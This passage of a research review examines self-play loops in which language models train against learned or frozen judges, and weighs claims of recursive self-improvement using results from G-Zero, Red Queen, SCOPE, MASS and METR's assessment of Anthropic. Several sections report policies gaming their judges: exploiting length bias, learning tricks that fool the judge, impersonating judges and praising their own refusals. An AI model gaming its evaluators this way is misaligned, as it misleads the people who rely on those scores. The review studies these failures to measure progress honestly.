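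The labels on combined answers improved as the solver did, passing 50% in round four and later reaching 70–80%. This may also explain why the frozen judge kept up with the co-adapted judge for three rounds, since the co-adapted judge had not yet had much to learn from. The combined answers were also more useful for training than the comparisons between solver and proposer. Leaving out the combined answers lowered the final open-ended score by 2.1 points, while leaving out the comparisons lowered it by 1.3.

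In the combined answers, the judge's new knowledge comes from extra computation. A model that can handle each part of a task may produce a better answer in several steps than in one, and the judge can learn to recognise the difference in quality. This makes sense for a travel plan, but it would help less with a problem that depends on a single insight, and it can't supply a fact the model doesn't know.

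The other pairs rely on the assumption that training has made the solver better at answering. If the solver has instead learned a trick that fools the judge, its answers will contain the trick and the proposer's may not. Training on the label then makes the judge favour the trick even more. The judge's scores don't set the labels, but they are used to train the solver, whose answers get the favourable label. Claude's agreement with these labels fell from 88% to about 66% over the run. Chu and colleagues attribute this to harder tasks, on which both models do badly, but the solver increasingly exploiting the judge could produce the same decline.

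The judge's accuracy on RM-Bench, a separate benchmark for reward models, rose from 92.6% to 94.0% over the run. On the hardest pairs, where the better answer is written in a plainer style than the worse one, it rose from 85.1% to 89.9%. This is reassuring, because a judge that was learning to reward polish would probably have got worse on those pairs.

### G-Zero: a hint instead of a score

*G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does not use a judge's score. A proposer writes a question and a hint, and the solver answers once with the hint and once without. DPO then trains the solver to prefer the answer it wrote with the hint, in the hope that it will learn to write such answers without one.

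The proposer's reward depends on how much the hint changes the solver's mind about its original answer. It is the average, over the tokens of that answer, of

log P(token without the hint) − log P(token with the hint),

minus penalties for long hints and repeated questions. If a hint lowers each token's probability from 0.5 to 0.4, for example, the reward before penalties is 0.22.

This measures change, which can be for the worse. Suppose the question is what the capital of Australia is, and the solver correctly answers "Canberra". A false hint that the capital is the country's largest city would make that answer less likely, and if the solver then wrote "Sydney", training would push it toward the wrong answer. G-Zero's new knowledge therefore depends on the assumption that hints improve answers.

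The theoretical guarantee depends on the same assumption. For an idealised version of the method, the shortfall from the best policy is at most about ε + √η, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. More data can shrink ε, but η measures the error from pairs in which the hinted answer was worse. If hints mislead the solver often enough, the guarantee is weak however long training lasts.

To limit the damage, the method trains only on the half of the pairs where the hint had the smaller effect, partly because a very influential hint may give the answer away. But the proposer's reward is still higher for hints with large effects.

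The gains were small. Over two rounds, the average across chat, instruction-following and mathematics measures rose from 33.95 to 35.43 for Qwen3-8B-Base and from 42.77 to 43.90 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Qwen's score on the open-ended chat benchmark fell slightly, while its score on the 2025 AIME problems rose from 7.2% to 12.4%.

G-Zero peaked in round two when Chu and colleagues ran it on Qwen3-4B-Base, scoring 47.41 on checkable tasks and 10.89 on open-ended ones. Their own method did considerably better even with its judge frozen, but through that judge it had knowledge from outside preferences, which G-Zero doesn't have.

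### Replacing evaluators that fail on known answers

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) gives the judge a more direct source of new knowledge. A language model edits the code and prompts of a set of agents, without changing any model's weights, and a search keeps exploring the more promising versions. One agent might write scientific papers while another reviews them.

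During each stage of the search, one frozen reviewer scores every writer. The search also produces rival reviewers and tests them on human-written papers with known accept or reject decisions. At the end of the stage, a rival replaces the frozen reviewer only if it does better on those papers. To guard against lucky results, the system compares cautious estimates of accuracy. With S correct decisions and F wrong ones, the estimate is the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) distribution. A reviewer with 80 correct decisions out of 100 therefore ranks above one with five out of five, because the first gets just over 0.7 and the second about 0.6.

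The comparison system used the same kind of search with a fixed evaluator. Four automated reviewers then judged 100 papers from each writer:

| Reviewer | Accepted, fixed-evaluator writer (%) | Accepted, Red Queen writer at similar cost (%) | Accepted, best Red Queen writer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sakana's prompted reviewer | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Published HyperAgents reviewer | 12 | 43 | 40 |
| Reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search | 64 | 81 | 86 |
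| Red Queen's own reviewer | 10 | 29 | 31 |
| Average | 21.8 | 38.8 | 40.5 |

The advantage doesn't depend on Red Queen's own reviewer, since the averages without it are 25.7%, 42.0% and 43.7%. The reviewers mostly agree on which writer is better, but they accepted anywhere from 5% to 86% of the best writer's papers. No person assessed the papers.

By the end of a further experiment, a fixed reviewer accepted all 75 of the writer's validation papers, so its verdicts could no longer be used to distinguish a better writer from a worse one. When the reviewer was replaced, acceptance stayed near 90%.

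Testing a reviewer on known decisions about human-written papers doesn't show how it treats AI-written ones. The reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted AI-written papers at up to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues therefore rewarded new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that the previous reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds at similar rates, but its accuracy on the known decisions was 80%, compared with 88% for the reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search. Rewarding those rejections also assumes that the AI-written papers deserved them, which nobody had established.

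The results for mathematical proofs were weaker. Three automated graders marked proofs of 20 Olympiad problems out of 7:

| Prover | Average mark | Average without Red Queen's grader | Full marks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built system | 4.07 | 4.08 | 55.0 |
| Fixed-evaluator search | 3.73 | 3.60 | 45.0 |
| Red Queen, best prover | 4.33 | 4.03 | 48.3 |

With an amount of search closer to that of the fixed-evaluator run, Red Queen only matched that run's average of 3.73. Its best prover took about four times as much search, and the averages have standard errors of around 0.4. Red Queen's own grader gave full marks to 60% of the best prover's proofs, while the other two graders gave full marks to 40% and 45%. The gap is only three or four proofs, but it is what one would expect if the prover and its grader had started to favor the same kinds of proofs.

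In programming, where tests already provided a fairly reliable judge, adding a changing code reviewer raised the number of held-out tasks solved from 21 to 23 out of 28 (75.0% to 82.1%). The reviewer's judgment probably didn't cause the gain, because the search found the winning programmer while the reviewers were still accepting more than 80% of failing patches. Only the final reviewer, which arrived later, rejected most failing patches, and it also rejected most of the patches that passed.

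Known answers keep the evaluator from drifting, but they also limit evaluation to what those answers can measure. The researchers' blog post about the system, *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026), acknowledges this limit and proposes adding other objectives while keeping the known answers as a guardrail.

### The costs of a moving judge

When the judge changes, its scores from different rounds stop being comparable. Let J₁ be the old judge and J₂ the new one. The change in the average score is then

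[J₂(new answers) − J₁(new answers)] + [J₁(new answers) − J₁(old answers)].

The first term measures the change in the judge and the second the change in the policy. Suppose the average score rises from 0.60 to 0.65. If the old judge would have given the new answers 0.75, the policy improved by the old standard and the judge became stricter. The policy got worse and the judge became more lenient if the old judge would have given them 0.55. Rescoring the new answers with a saved copy of the old judge separates the two cases, although a policy can still raise the second term by exploiting the old judge.

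For J-Zero, this mainly makes progress harder to track, because each update compares answers scored by the same judge. The problem is bigger for a search that uses stored scores to choose between agents, so Iacob and colleagues erase every score that depended on a replaced evaluator. When they kept the old scores, a new evaluator barely changed the ranking of the agents. After scores are erased, some agents have to be evaluated again, so the system considers replacing evaluators only when the total number of evaluations has doubled. Even if it rescored everything each time, it would add at most twice the original number of evaluations.

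The more serious problem is that the judge and the policy can come to share the same mistakes. The policy learns to produce outputs the judge scores highly, and the judge trains on those outputs. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that this mutual adaptation can stabilise shared errors, and recommends outside preference data or strong adversarial competition as a safeguard.

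*Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (2026) reports that training a model and its reward together improved results only temporarily on MBPP, the programming benchmark that supplied the training problems. The model drifted from its starting point, and the gains didn't carry over to a second benchmark, HumanEval. A comparison run without co-evolution improved HumanEval accuracy by about 2 points at its selected checkpoint.

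*A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play* (Sarr, 2026) makes the drift easier to see with a toy simulation that has only 4,096 possible outputs. Each output had a fixed true quality, so every average could be computed exactly. The policy and the judge were small neural networks, and the judge's initial estimate of quality was partly accurate.

| How the judge changed | Final quality | Judge's correlation with true quality |
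|---|---|---|
| After every policy update | 1.59 | 0.45 |
| Never | 1.61 | 0.72 |
| After every ten policy updates | 1.91 | 0.67 |
| Every ten updates, with some true scores | 1.98 | 0.72 |
| Continuous correction towards true quality | 2.21 | 0.99 |

With frequent updates, true quality rose once and then almost stopped improving, while the judge's own score kept rising. The policy had quickly narrowed to a few outputs, and the judge then trained on little else. Slower updates gave the policy more time to explore before the judge drifted. Sarr reports the best of several settings for the slower schedules. The simulation contains no language or real tasks, so it illustrates a mechanism but can't predict how a large model would behave.

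### Keeping the judge fixed but giving it more to read

*SCOPE* reports steady gains with a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge. The proposer uses a Wikipedia document to write a task, and the judge uses the same document to write a checklist. The solver doesn't see the document and has to search for the information. Each document brings outside information into the loop, so the judge can check a date or a sum of money that it might not have known by itself.

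Over six rounds, Qwen3-8B's average on eight open-ended benchmarks rose as follows:

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 37.7 | 39.7 | 41.9 | 43.1 | 43.9 | 44.4 | 44.8 |

After three rounds it scored higher than the 41.5 reached by a version trained with the same judge on about 9,000 human-selected prompts. Another language model graded these benchmarks. Short factual questions with known answers are a better check, and on these the three models tested gained 7.8 to 13.8 points in three rounds. Part of the early gain came from learning how to use the search tool.

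Freezing the proposer after the first round lowered the open-ended score in round three from 43.1 to 40.5 because the tasks became too easy for the solver, as in the earlier theorem-proving experiment. A loop can therefore level off even if its judge is still good enough.

The frozen judge was still exploitable. It tended to rate long answers higher, and without a penalty for length the score fell to 32.8 in round three, below its starting point. Without a check that tasks were specific and related to their documents, the proposer produced increasingly generic tasks and the score fell to 37.4. Both versions had seemed to work for the first two rounds.

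The quality of the checklist mattered more than the quality of the marking. Using a 4-billion-parameter model to write the checklists lowered the score by 2.8 points, while varying the size of the model that applied them from 4 to 32 billion parameters changed it by only 0.7 points. The checklists written by the smaller model often left out specific facts from the document, so almost any answer on the right topic could pass.

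## What this means for claims of recursive self-improvement

People often cite AlphaZero as a preview of what AI could do outside games. The larger idea is recursive self-improvement, in which a system's improvements make it better at improving itself. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines" and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Salvaggio (2026) quotes the passage in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* and doubts that current systems are close.

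Arguments from AlphaZero tend to run three claims together:

- A closed loop can pass human level where the judge is exact.
- The same kind of loop can pass human level in open-ended work, such as research or advice.
- Each gain makes the next one easier.

### What would support each claim

AlphaZero's results support the claim about exact judges for chess, shogi and Go, though KataGo's defeats show that a superhuman program can still have serious weaknesses. AlphaProof is weaker evidence for a closed loop, because people supplied most of the problems it worked on.

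For open-ended work, evidence of recursive self-improvement would come from comparing the system with human experts. Graders who had no part in training would assess the work without knowing who had produced it. They would need to be careful, because the Llama policy that praised its own refusals also fooled an outside judge. The system would also have to stay ahead of the experts as training continued, since early gains can reverse. None of the loops described so far has passed such a test.

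A rising score can't establish the third claim. Suppose a loop gains 10 points in its first round, on a scale with no upper limit, and each later gain is r times the one before. If r is 0.5, the total gain never exceeds 20 points. If r is 1, the loop gains 10 points every round, and if r is 1.1, the 25th round alone adds nearly 100. An explosion needs r to stay above 1 for many rounds. But r can be below 1 even while the system gets better at improving itself, if the remaining problems get harder. The test therefore has to separate the system's skill at making improvements from the difficulty of the remaining problems.

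AlphaZero fed its gains back into training, since a better network improved the search. But people wrote its learning algorithm, which never changed. Its rating climbed quickly at first and then levelled off.

### The dispute over the AlphaZero analogy

Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had argued since 2008 about whether one AI project could pull far ahead of the rest of the world in a short time. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky took AlphaGo Zero as evidence that it could. The program was stronger than its predecessor, even though it had a simpler design and did not use the Go knowledge humans had built up over centuries. Hanson had expected accumulated knowledge and many specialised components to matter more than any single design. In *What Evidence in AlphaGo Zero?* (2017), he replied that success at one narrow game is weak evidence of how many separate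 tools a broadly capable AI would need.

Yudkowsky was right that human knowledge of Go turned out to be unnecessary. But Go has a perfect simulator and an exact judge, which few other tasks have. AlphaGo Zero also didn't design its successor, so it is at most indirect evidence about recursive self-improvement.

The analogy is harder to defend for language models, because sceptics see no clear source of improvement. AlphaZero uses computation to explore a game that its rules describe completely, so more exploration can always reveal better play. The sceptics argue that a model trained from scratch on another language model's verdicts has nothing similar to explore. It would probably find strange text that the judge scores highly well before it learned the knowledge the judge contains. They accept that training a model on its own best answers helps, but say that this mainly makes the model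 faster at producing answers it could already reach, and that the gains run out after two or three rounds.

Others accept that gains from self-play with a fixed judge have a limit but see no reason for the limit to be low. For example, a model can take a correct solution, insert a mistake, and practise finding the mistake and recovering from it. It can compare its recovery with the original solution, which makes checking the recovery easier than solving a new problem. This can keep working as long as the model recognises good answers more easily than it produces them.

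The experiments support parts of both positions. Policies exploited lone judges, sometimes by impersonating them. But Kenton and colleagues' policy surpassed its judge at competition mathematics before the policy's accuracy fell, and SCOPE's scores rose for six rounds with a frozen judge, helped by outside documents. So improvement doesn't always stop after two or three rounds. A limit can also be far above human level, as perfect play is for AlphaZero.

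### Does self-training have to fail?

Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, makes a more general argument. Let P be the distribution of real data and Q_t the model's distribution after t rounds. In each round, the model trains on a mixture of real data and its own outputs:

α_t P + (1 − α_t) Q_t,

where α_t is the share of real data. If that share is a constant α above zero and the model can fit the mixture exactly, then

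Q_t = [1 − (1 − α)^t] P + (1 − α)^t Q₀.

If 10% of the training data in each round is real, the weight on the starting model falls to about 12% after 20 rounds, and the model approaches P. A model trained only on its own outputs stays unchanged if it reproduces them perfectly.

Real training uses a finite sample, which makes things worse. An answer with a probability of one in 1,000 has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000. If the next model copies the frequencies in that sample, the missing answer never returns. Zenil proves that, under such assumptions, diversity falls on average. But the loss can be slow. If diversity is measured as the chance that two random answers differ, each round with N samples reduces it by a fraction 1/N on average, so halving it takes about 690 rounds with 1,000 samples. Small errors also accumulate, and real data does less to pull the model back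 towards P as its share approaches zero.

Zenil's proof depends on the assumption that the model copies its outputs, good and bad alike. In self-play, the judge's scores can make a correct answer become more common even if it starts out rare. The proof therefore doesn't cover loops where the judge is an exact checker or a frozen language model, or even loops where the model filters its own answers.

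In the original paper, Zenil accepts AlphaZero as an exception but extends the conclusion to every system "where the ground truth is not strictly encoded in a formal, executable environment". That extension goes beyond the proof. Zenil reasons that a learned judge would collapse in the same way as the policy, which could happen if the judge trained on the policy's outputs. A frozen judge can't collapse, because it doesn't train. A policy can exploit it, but that is a different failure, and the policy may make real gains first.

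A later version defines "closed" more carefully. A model doesn't count as closed if it plays a formal game, submits proofs to a sound checker or runs code against a trusted benchmark. The argument then no longer conflicts with AlphaZero, but it now depends largely on this definition. Schaul counts a system with a built-in proof checker as closed, so the two accounts can agree on how such a system behaves and still disagree on whether to call it closed.

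Zenil invokes the data processing inequality but accepts, in the later version, that a system can still use added computation to work out more consequences of what it already knows. In one experiment, Zenil held the first 16 observations fixed in each of 48 small environments and let the learner consider a wider range of possible explanations, and its predictions beyond the data improved. In another, a learner became perfectly consistent with evidence it had generated itself, but its performance on outside tests stayed flat. Its improvements accumulated when it had independently verified observations.

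Zenil concludes that lasting self-improvement needs "symbolic model synthesis", in which the system builds explicit explanations, such as programs or equations, and tests them. He allows that a neural network might learn to do this internally, so the essential requirement is a test that can reject the system's proposals. A system could meet that requirement with very little human-written data, for example by designing experiments and learning from the results. The argument is therefore a useful warning about self-imitation, but a weak basis for predicting when recursive self-improvement might happen.

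### Repeated improvement and recursive improvement

Three 2026 reviews of the field separate repeated improvement from recursive improvement, though they draw the line in different places.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and distinguishes bounded refinement, in which a fixed outside evaluator judges the results, from open-ended recursion, in which a system also changes the criteria or mechanisms of improvement. Nearly all the papers study bounded refinement. Chen, Wang and Qu also observe that demonstrated gains are larger when the checker is stronger, with formal verifiers the strongest and a model's own opinion of its work the weakest. This pattern broadly fits the experiments with games, programs and language models.

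"Bounded" can mislead, however, since it also describes AlphaZero. The third claim can still be true with a fixed evaluator, because a system could get better at finding changes that pass the same test of success.

In their survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wen and colleagues (2026) count repeated optimisation as recursive self-improvement only if the gains also strengthen the system's capacity to produce more gains. They find that existing systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, improve how they make later ones, but they don't find evidence of reliably accelerating improvement.

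Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, examined what evidence researchers actually report. They found 114 eligible studies, 90 of which described their own system as recursive self-improvement:

| Claim or practice | Evidence | Studies it applies to | Studies that report it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final system is better | Tests on tasks never used to select changes | 90 | 54 |
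| Gains accumulate | Tests across several rounds | 45 | 27 |
| The loop works again | At least two full reruns, with their results tested | 90 | 20 |
| The improver got better | Old and new improver start from the same system with the same budget | 26 | 4 |

A language-model assistant did the first round of coding. People then checked a random sample and found tests on unused tasks in 41% of those studies, compared with 64% of the studies outside the sample. The true number in the first row is therefore probably lower than the one shown.

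These standards matter because a loop can seem to improve when it has not. Suppose a program tries 99 changes, none of which helps, and keeps each one that scores higher than the best so far. If the scores contain independent random noise, Chen, Zhu and Zheng calculate that it will accept 4.2 changes on average. If the noise is also bell-shaped, the final score will be about 2.5 standard deviations above the first on average, which is a gain of five points by chance if the standard deviation is two points.

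Growing gains also don't prove that the improver is better. Suppose systems A and B both score zero, and any improver would raise A's score to 0.1 and B's to 0.8. If an old improver works on A and a new one works on B, the new one appears eight times as effective, although the two are equally good. Giving both improvers the same starting system solves this problem. One project, MetaRSI, did this with two copies of a released system. The original improver added 4.9 points and the updated one added 7.2.

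Even this result covers only one step. To show that improvement compounds, researchers would have to repeat the comparison over several generations and find that the differences grow. Two projects in the audit compared several generations of improver from the same starting point, but neither stated that the budgets were equal.

### Multi-Agent Self-Supervision

Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, present one of the more carefully tested systems. They call it MASS. In each cycle, one language model, initially Qwen3.6-27B, works in three roles:

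1. As optimiser, it writes a workflow, which divides a research task among copies of the model and specifies what each must report.
2. The copies carry out the workflow and produce code, results and a report.
3. As judge, the model compares this work with the best so far, and its comments guide the next workflow.

After several attempts at each task, the model runs the best workflow 18 times and ranks the results. It then trains on records of the 15 best runs, with the workflow removed from the main prompt, so that it learns to organise the work without instructions. The updated model takes over all three roles in the next cycle.

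The judge therefore changes after every cycle. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 assessed the reported results, but the loop never used their verdicts. Their assessments are a better check than the model's own opinion, though all three are language models and may share some biases.

Lee and colleagues ran two cycles. Training used eight tasks in finance, robotics and pharmacy, and three others served as tests. They also tried public benchmarks, including MLR-Bench, which asks for a complete machine-learning paper, and two programming benchmarks scored by hidden tests:

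| Measure | Start | After one cycle | After two cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against the previous version, test tasks (%) | – | 53.9 | 60.8 |
| Model's verdicts that matched the outside judges' (%) | 73 | 91 | 93 |
| MLR-Bench, overall score out of 10 | 1.58 | 1.80 | 2.40 |
| MLR-Bench, papers delivered out of 60 | 31 | 36 | 50 |
| MLR-Bench, average score of delivered papers | 3.07 | 3.00 | 2.88 |
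| ScienceAgentBench (%) | 28.8 | 30.4 | 31.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, programming (%) | 37.5 | 35.3 | 35.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified, programming (%) | 62.6 | 61.8 | 61.1 |

The paper describes the gains on the test tasks as increasing, from 53.9% to 60.8%. Two numbers can't establish a trend, and these two are uncertain. The 53.9% comes from 30 pairs of outputs with six verdicts each, and its standard error is around nine points if the verdicts on each pair mostly agree. After the first cycle, the model also lost slightly more verdicts than it won on two of the three test tasks, so its overall lead came from the third.

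On MLR-Bench, scores rose along with the number of finished papers. An unfinished paper scores zero, so finishing more of them raises the average even if none of them is better. The same pattern appeared on AstaBench, another research benchmark. The average score for finished papers fell, but Lee and colleagues note that each version finished a different set of tasks, so the drop doesn't prove that quality fell. Finishing more often is a gain, but a narrower one than getting better at research. Programming scores fell slightly, so the gains didn't extend to every kind of work.

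Some of the improvement also came from the model using existing ability more often. On the 11 tasks used for training or testing, the model delegated work in one of 110 runs before training and in 87 after two cycles. The once-trained model's win rate across these tasks was 62.4%, but it fell to 53.5% when Lee and colleagues told both that model and the original to organise a team.

The best evidence for recursion comes from a different comparison, in which the original model carried out workflows written by itself and by its once-trained successor. The successor's workflows won 64% of the time. Chen, Zhu and Zheng appear to count this among the four comparisons that meet their standard. But the successor had already trained on eight of the 12 tasks involved, so some of its advantage may come from familiarity with them. There was no equivalent test of the model after two cycles. MASS therefore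 provides some evidence that one cycle can make a system a better improver, but no evidence that further cycles increase the effect.

### What AI companies report

AI companies' systems learn from experiments, users, staff and newly collected data as well as from their own outputs, so the companies aren't running closed self-play. Zenil's argument therefore doesn't refute their claims of recursive self-improvement, nor does AlphaZero's success prove them.

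Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as a system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". It says that this hasn't happened and isn't inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. According to Fortune (2026), the essay reports that Claude, Anthropic's model, writes more than 80% of the code the company merges, and that engineers ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025. Chen, Wang and Qu say the essay identifies choosing research directions as the remaining bottleneck.

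Producing eight times as much code speeds up research by less than eight times, because coding is only part of the work. Suppose coding used to take 60% of a research project's time, and AI makes it eight times as fast. The project then takes 47.5% of its former time, so research goes about 2.1 times as fast. Even instant coding would raise that only to 2.5. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reads the eightfold figure as evidence that researchers' productivity has plausibly more than doubled.

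Surveying staff is another way to measure the effect. METR (2026) reviewed the part of an earlier Anthropic risk report on automated research and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The problems included the sample size, the framing of the survey and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions.

In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, a more direct study commissioned by Anthropic. According to Salvaggio's summary of its main estimate, Anthropic's benchmark scores rose as much in the past year as they would have in two years at the previous pace. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. On a simple reading, AI assistance added roughly 0.8 years of progress in one year.

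That would be a large effect, and it is evidence that AI systems are helping to produce better AI systems. It doesn't yet show that each gain makes the next one easier. A lasting doubling of speed would produce twice as much progress every year, with no further acceleration. The third claim requires the faster progress to produce models that speed up research again, by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the remaining problems.

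Salvaggio also objects that the benchmarks cover tasks with automatically checkable answers, and points to a test of more open-ended research. Researchers gave AI agents the questions behind papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet published, and the papers' human authors graded the results. The agents could build experiments, but did badly at choosing hypotheses, using feedback and abandoning failed approaches. Unpublished papers and expert graders make this a good test of the claim about open-ended work. But the results apply to the models of mid-2026, and an agent that can't lead research can still speed it up considerably.

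### Which of a company's judges could be exploited?

Some parts of AI development have nearly exact judges. If a program trains the same model in less time, timing the run can confirm the gain. A change that cuts the cost of training by 20% lets the same budget pay for 25% more training, which may then produce a better programmer. A company could therefore get recursive gains from a fixed judge without solving open-ended evaluation. The judge still has to check that the faster program works on new inputs, or a model could pass by writing a program that handles only the tested ones. The gains may also shrink as less waste remains.

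Benchmarks also stay fixed until somebody replaces them. Developers who repeatedly choose the version with the highest score will benefit from luck, as in the example with 99 useless changes. Training on similar tasks can also raise a score more than it raises general ability. METR's estimate starts from how fast benchmark scores rise, so if developers have become better at targeting benchmarks, some of the apparent acceleration won't carry over to other work.

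The share of merged code written by Claude depends on who approves the changes. If engineers review each change closely, the code passes a partly independent check. If other copies of Claude do most of the reviewing, the process is closer to a model judging its own answers, and errors that all the copies miss could accumulate. The amount of code is an even weaker measure, because a model can easily write more than a task needs.

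Users and staff can notice problems that no benchmark covers, and their standards change as models improve. But they can also reward the wrong thing, for instance by preferring answers that sound confident. Research directions are even harder to judge, because it can take months or years to find out whether an idea was worth pursuing, and nobody sees what the rejected ideas would have produced.

A company could test the third claim more directly by giving an older and a newer model the same codebase, computing budget and number of weeks to improve a training method, then measuring the results on data that neither had used. Repeating this with each new model would show whether the advantage of one generation over the last was growing. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic has evidence of this kind. According to Salvaggio, the company redacted what METR considered the most useful evidence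 for its estimate, reportedly because it might help competitors.
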